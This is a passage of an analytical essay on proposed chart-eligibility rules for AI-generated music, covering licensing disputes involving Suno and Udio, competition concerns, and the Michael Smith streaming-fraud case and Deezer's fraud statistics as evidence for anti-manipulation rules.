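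Universal and Sony dispute this, alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). According to Axios, v6 builds on what Suno learned from its earlier models about technique and users' preferences. This is one difficulty for Suno, because users formed those preferences while listening to the output of models trained without permission. Whether that makes v6 unauthorised is a new question, and copyright law does not normally protect knowledge of what listeners like.

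Songwriters' rights are another difficulty. A-ha released "Take On Me" on a Warner label, so Warner may be able to license the recording while PRS is still in court over the song. A chart compiler that checks only for recording licences would overlook the songwriters whose societies are suing Suno in Europe and Canada.

The three readings give these results:

| Model | No court has found it unlawful | Every major has licensed it | Owners of the material used have licensed it |
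|---|---|---|---|
| Suno before v6 | Fails in Germany for the models in the GEMA case, subject to appeal | Fails | Fails |
| Suno v6 | Passes so far | Fails | Disputed |
| Udio's original models | Pass so far | Fail, because of Sony | Fail |

The fairest test is whether the owners of the training material gave permission, but a chart compiler cannot check this alone. Sony needed a lawsuit, access to secured rooms and a fingerprint database to find out what was in Udio's training data. A compiler has none of these, so it would have to trust the AI company's own account or an outside certifier such as Fairly Trained. IFPI could help by publishing a list of accepted models for artists to check before they record.

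### Songs made before a licence

The list would need to name models and dates as well as companies. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno promised to retire its older models as part of its November 2025 settlement with Warner, but did so only when v6 came out on 9 September 2026. For about ten months, Suno had a major-label licence while its users were still making songs on models trained without one.

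Suppose someone generated a song on one of those models in March 2026 and it became a hit in October. If the compiler looks at the company's status in the week of the chart, the song might qualify, and a licence would also clear everything users had made before it was signed. Artists could then hold back a finished song until their service signed a deal. If the compiler looks at when the artist made the song, it needs a date and a model version. An ISRC contains neither, and nor does a declaration that AI "partly" made a recording.

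Judging a song by the model that made it is more consistent, because a later contract doesn't change what the model trained on. But v6, the new model, accepts audio as input, so a user could upload the March song and generate a new version. The condition covers every service used to develop a recording, so it should also cover the old model, but the new file might contain no evidence that the old model was used.

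Licences also end. Universal describes its ElevenLabs agreement as "multi-year", and songs can return to the charts long after their release, as one by Tim McGraw did after 20 years. A compiler that checks the service's current status could exclude a returning song that was eligible when it was new. It would be fairer to let a song keep its status if the service had permission when the artist made it.

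### Terms that keep songs inside a service

If a fully licensed service is a "walled garden", meaning its terms require users to keep their songs on its platform, songs released elsewhere still fail the separate condition that they comply with the service's terms. A settlement between Sony and Udio would therefore not be enough to make Udio users' songs eligible to chart if Udio's terms included this restriction.

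The major labels can influence chart eligibility through their licences as well as through the chart rules. A label negotiating with an AI company can ask it to keep users' songs inside the service, and the July principles would turn that private contract term into a chart rule. The label has a legitimate reason to ask, since songs that stay inside the service do not compete with its artists on Spotify.

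Suno is more open and lets subscribers download songs, though it has capped the number each month. A subscriber who has used up the allowance might record a song from the computer's sound output. Doing so might breach Suno's terms, but a chart compiler could hardly tell the recording from a permitted download by listening.

Fingerprints could make this condition easier to enforce. Udio works with Audible Magic to fingerprint its output, and Suno has committed to fingerprinting and watermarking. If the companies allowed it, a distributor could check each upload for songs that were not supposed to leave a service. A match would identify the service, but not which plan the user had.

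### The competition objection

Universal and Sony are suing Suno, while Warner, BMG and Believe have agreements with it. All five companies proposed a rule under which musicians' eligibility for the charts can depend on whether the AI service they use is authorised. This gives musicians who want a hit a reason to choose licensed services, so a label could charge more for a licence that comes with access to the charts. Axios reports that Suno's agreements give rights holders a share of its revenue. Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, believes Warner also obtained an ownership stake in Suno.

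Suno has made a similar accusation in court, though not about charts. In September it accused Universal and Sony of "anticompetitive activities that extend an unlawful monopoly" over music. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that in October Suno also pleaded copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use a copyright to control more than the law allows. It is hard to find a public statement from Suno or Udio on the chart principles, or any sign that a competition authority is examining the principles.

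A strict rule could hurt some independent musicians badly. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishes the songs with his producers. If the principles cover demos and "authorised" means a licence from every major label, his finished records could be ineligible for the charts. Other musicians want more protection from Suno. In September, Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action accusing the company of exploiting their names and likenesses without consent. Suno says the claims have no merit.

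ARIA has given the most direct reply to the competition objection. It says its rule is not anti-competitive because the standard is published, applies to everyone from the same date and comes with a process for disputes. It also calls independent artists' worry that the rule could keep them out "a fair concern". But ARIA's rule omits the test for authorised services, which raises the most serious competition problem. The same defence is weaker for IFPI's text, because a standard is open only if people can tell in advance whether they meet it, and Suno users have no way to tell whether they meet IFPI's.

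Supporters can also point out that eight of the eleven companies behind the proposal are not majors, which makes it less likely that the three largest companies designed the rule only for themselves. But all eight are music companies with rights to protect, and none represents unsigned musicians who use AI or the companies that make the tools.

The companies' interests conflict. Warner, BMG and Believe share in Suno's revenue, so they would gain nothing from a rule that kept its users off the charts. They may have been able to sign the same text as Universal and Sony only because it does not define "authorised". This conflict makes a joint campaign against Suno unlikely, but it does not protect smaller services. Suno has raised more than $400 million this year and can pay for licences. A start-up may not be able to, and an openly available model that people run on their own computers may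 have no company behind it to sign a licence.

The danger to competition therefore depends largely on which reading compilers choose. Requiring a licence from every major would give each one a veto over its rivals' business partners as well as over AI companies. If compilers require permission only from the owners of the material used, a small service can qualify without a licence from Universal, Sony or Warner by commissioning its own music or using recordings that are out of copyright.

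## Fake streams and the rule against chart manipulation

A song can fail the July principles if its streams raise "manipulation concerns", even if it was made on a service that every major label has licensed. With this condition, the record companies linked AI tracks to streaming fraud. That link is real, and the American case against Michael Smith is the best-documented example. But Smith was after royalties, and the method that suits royalty fraud is nearly the opposite of the one that gets a song into a chart.

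### How Michael Smith's bots worked

Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, ran his scheme from 2017 to 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), he opened thousands of accounts on services such as Spotify and Apple Music, used software to play his own songs on them continuously, and collected the royalties.

He bought email addresses in bulk and paid helpers to register accounts under invented names. He usually chose family plans, which cost the least per user, and paid with debit cards. To get the cards, he told the company that issued them that the names belonged to his employees. He had as many as 10,000 accounts at a time. They played music in browser tabs on rented cloud computers, and he disguised their connections so that the services would not see them all coming from his home.

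In October 2017 Smith emailed himself the arithmetic:

52 cloud accounts × 20 bots × 636 songs a day = 661,440 streams a day

At his estimate of half a cent per stream, that was $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

Smith owned far too few songs for this. He first used a music publicist's catalogue, then tried selling fake streams to other musicians. In 2018 he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company, who later agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum fee, each song cost between 20 cents and $2. The executive joked in an email that the product was "instant music" rather than music. Smith eventually received hundreds of thousands of these songs and gave them random titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and random artist names, such as "Calm Baseball".

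In February 2024, Smith boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which is about 0.3 cents a stream. Prosecutors alleged that he had taken more than $10 million. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, one of the three counts, and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. The forfeiture is the most reliable of these totals because Smith agreed to it.

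Judge John Koeltl was due to sentence him on 29 July, the day the record companies proposed their chart rules, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m using hundreds of thousands of AI*. He was sentenced on 6 October. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison For Super Intelligence-Assisted* (2026) calls the case the department's first criminal charge over AI-assisted streaming fraud.

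Prosecutors had wanted a term closer to four years, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). Smith's lawyers argued that he should avoid prison, partly on the grounds that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters. That claim is hard to accept because streaming services divide a share of their revenue according to plays, so money paid for fake plays leaves less for everyone else.

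### Many songs or one

A million plays earn about the same whether they all go to one song or are spread over 100,000 songs with ten plays each. Smith therefore lost little by spreading his plays, and concentrating them could get his music removed. In March 2018, a distributor warned him about suspicious plays of a single song, and in October it told him that it planned to remove all his releases. That month he wrote to two associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". In May 2019 he told an associate, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

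WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that his accounts generated 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023. If he spread them evenly over 200,000 songs, a guess consistent with "hundreds of thousands", each song received

80,900,000 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 405 plays in the month

or fewer than 100 a week. The average song in the British top 40 drew 1.7 million streams a week in 2022, about 18,000 times as many.

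Someone who wants to push a song up the charts, by contrast, has to concentrate fake plays on it in a single week, and the more there are, the more the song stands out. If Smith had used all his bots on one song, they could in theory have produced about 19 million streams a week, more than twice the average for a British number one.

Chart compilers can make this much harder by limiting how many plays they count from each account, as Luminate does. Suppose the limit were ten plays of a song a day, an invented figure. Smith's 10,000 accounts could then add at most

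10,000 × 10 × 7 = 700,000 plays a week

which is less than half the British top 40 average. Luminate's other main filter, which counts only logged-in users, would not have stopped him, because his bots logged in and he paid for their subscriptions.

AI was useful to Smith because it supplied many songs for very little money. But someone faking a hit needs only one song, and bots can play a human recording as easily as a generated one. Evidence that fraudsters use AI tracks to collect royalties is therefore weak evidence that an AI song on a chart got there by fraud.

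It still has some value, because an operator can use the same accounts for either purpose. Smith's attempt to sell streams to other musicians shows how the two kinds of fraud can overlap. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, says companies that promote bots present them to musicians as a legitimate way to grow their brand. Musicians who buy plays for that reason want to look popular, which is also the motive for manipulating a chart. But they already have their own songs, so this risk is not specific to AI.

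The prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that any of Smith's songs had charted. The record companies also didn't name an AI track that had charted through fake streams, judging by Music Business Worldwide's account of their July release. The compilers that kept out Jacub's song and "I Run" gave reasons unrelated to fake streams. Successful manipulation might never become public, so the lack of an example doesn't prove it hasn't happened. But an example would have strengthened the companies' case for their rule.

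### What "up to 85%" means

The best-known figure linking AI music to fraud comes from the streaming service Deezer, which announced in January that up to 85% of streams on fully AI-made tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, "depending on the month" (Deezer, 2026). The 85% is therefore for the worst month, and the average for the year was lower unless every month was equally bad. In the announcement, Deezer gave no monthly figures and did not explain how it identifies fake streams. Two months earlier, it had put the maximum at 70%.

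The fraud figure sometimes appears without the words "up to". NE Herald's *Shocking shift 44 pct of tracks on Deezer are AI generated* quotes a Deezer statement that "a majority (85%)" of these streams are fraudulent. In an October 2026 Deezer press release, Wendel used "up to" again but still gave only the 2025 figure.

Deezer itself decided which tracks were AI-made and which plays were fake, and a high figure helps it sell its AI detector. But Deezer withholds royalties for the streams it considers fake, so distributors would have reason to complain if it were often wrong.

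Its own policy probably raises the percentage. Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations reduces genuine listening but has little effect on bots, which play whatever their operator chooses. Suppose AI tracks would otherwise get 40 genuine plays and 60 fake ones, a fake share of 60%. If the policy halves the genuine plays, the fake share rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%, although the amount of fraud hasn't changed.

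Taken at face value, the maximum leaves 15% of the streams as genuine. Since fully AI-made tracks account for between 1% and 3% of Deezer's streams, genuine listening to them would be

1% × 0.15 = 0.15% of all streams, at the lower end

3% × 0.15 = 0.45% of all streams, at the upper end

If only 60% were fake in a typical month, the range would be 0.4% to 1.2%. Even a small share can include a hit. On a service with a billion plays a week, 0.15% is 1.5 million plays, and a single popular song could account for many of them. Listeners also have some curiosity about AI music, since 61% of streaming users in the November survey that Wendel reports said they would listen to fully AI-made music at least once.

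Deezer also reported that 8% of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the fraud involved AI tracks. Even at the top of both ranges, fake plays of fully AI-made tracks were

3% × 0.85 = 2.55% of all streams

That leaves at least 5.45 of the 8 percentage points, or more than two-thirds of the fake streams, on other music, though AI tracks that Deezer failed to recognise would change the split. A play of an AI track is much more likely to be fake than a play of another track, where the same figures imply a rate of roughly 6% to 7%. The record companies are right that AI tracks are associated with fake streams, but a rule limited to AI recordings does not address most of the fraud.

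Deezer goes further and concludes that the main purpose of uploading AI tracks is fraud. This doesn't follow from the 85%, which is a share of streams, not uploaders. Many uploaders may commit no fraud and have no audience. If one uploader in a hundred runs bots that generate 850 plays, and the other 99 have 150 genuine plays between them, 85% of the streams are fake but only 1% of the uploaders are fraudsters.

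A more basic problem with applying Deezer's 85% figure to the chart rules is that it covers only fully AI-made tracks, which the July principles already exclude because people did not substantially make them. The manipulation condition makes a difference only to recordings that pass the human-made test, such as a singer's record with generated strings, and the figure doesn't cover those.

### What compilers could already remove

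Chart compilers had rules against manipulation long before July 2026. The edition of the Code of Practice that ARIA published on 1 September 2025 covered every recording, however it was made. A stream counted only if it lasted long enough to earn a royalty and a consumer in Australia had requested it. ARIA therefore already had grounds to reject plays by bots, which are not consumers. ARIA also refused sales and streaming figures from artists, fan clubs and their websites unless they could prove their independence or supply regular outside audits. Its example of an improper advantage was a label paying a shop to influence sales and chart rankings.

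Besides deleting suspicious sales, ARIA could already stop tracking a title if its supplier had broken the Code. The main differences from IFPI's version of the July principles are these:

| | ARIA's Code, September 2025 | July principles |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings covered | All | Those developed with generative AI |
| What triggers action | An abnormal pattern that nobody can explain, or a breach that ARIA considers probable | Reason to believe that the recording raises manipulation concerns |
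| What the compiler removes | The abnormal figures, or the title after a breach | The whole recording |

The July principles therefore make it easier to exclude a song but not to detect fake plays. The streaming services keep the account records that could expose a bot network, so any fake plays they miss look like ordinary listening to the chart compiler.

Deterrence is a good reason to exclude the whole recording. If a chart compiler only deletes the fake plays, a cheat who is caught loses only the money spent on bots, and the song keeps the position its genuine plays earned. Cheating is riskier if the song loses that position too. But the same reasoning applies to people who buy plays for recordings made without AI.

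Exclusion can also punish an artist who unknowingly hired a promoter that used bots. But compilers cannot simply accept an artist's denial. When a streaming service accused Smith of fraud in 2019, he demanded proof and said he had worked with promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate".

Smith's case also suggests that people who fake plays are the most likely to escape a rule limited to AI recordings, because they may well lie about using AI too. When the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays American songwriters their streaming royalties, stopped his payments in 2023, his representatives insisted that his works were "human-authored". Such a lie would let them avoid the July condition unless someone exposed it.

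A compiler should therefore base any concern on the song's own plays. For example, thousands of accounts playing it at the same regular intervals would be suspicious. If Deezer's statistic or Smith's conviction were enough, every AI-assisted song would raise a concern, and meeting the other five conditions would be pointless. ARIA's clause 7.9 is better designed in this respect because it applies to sales and streams, whether or not the artist used AI.
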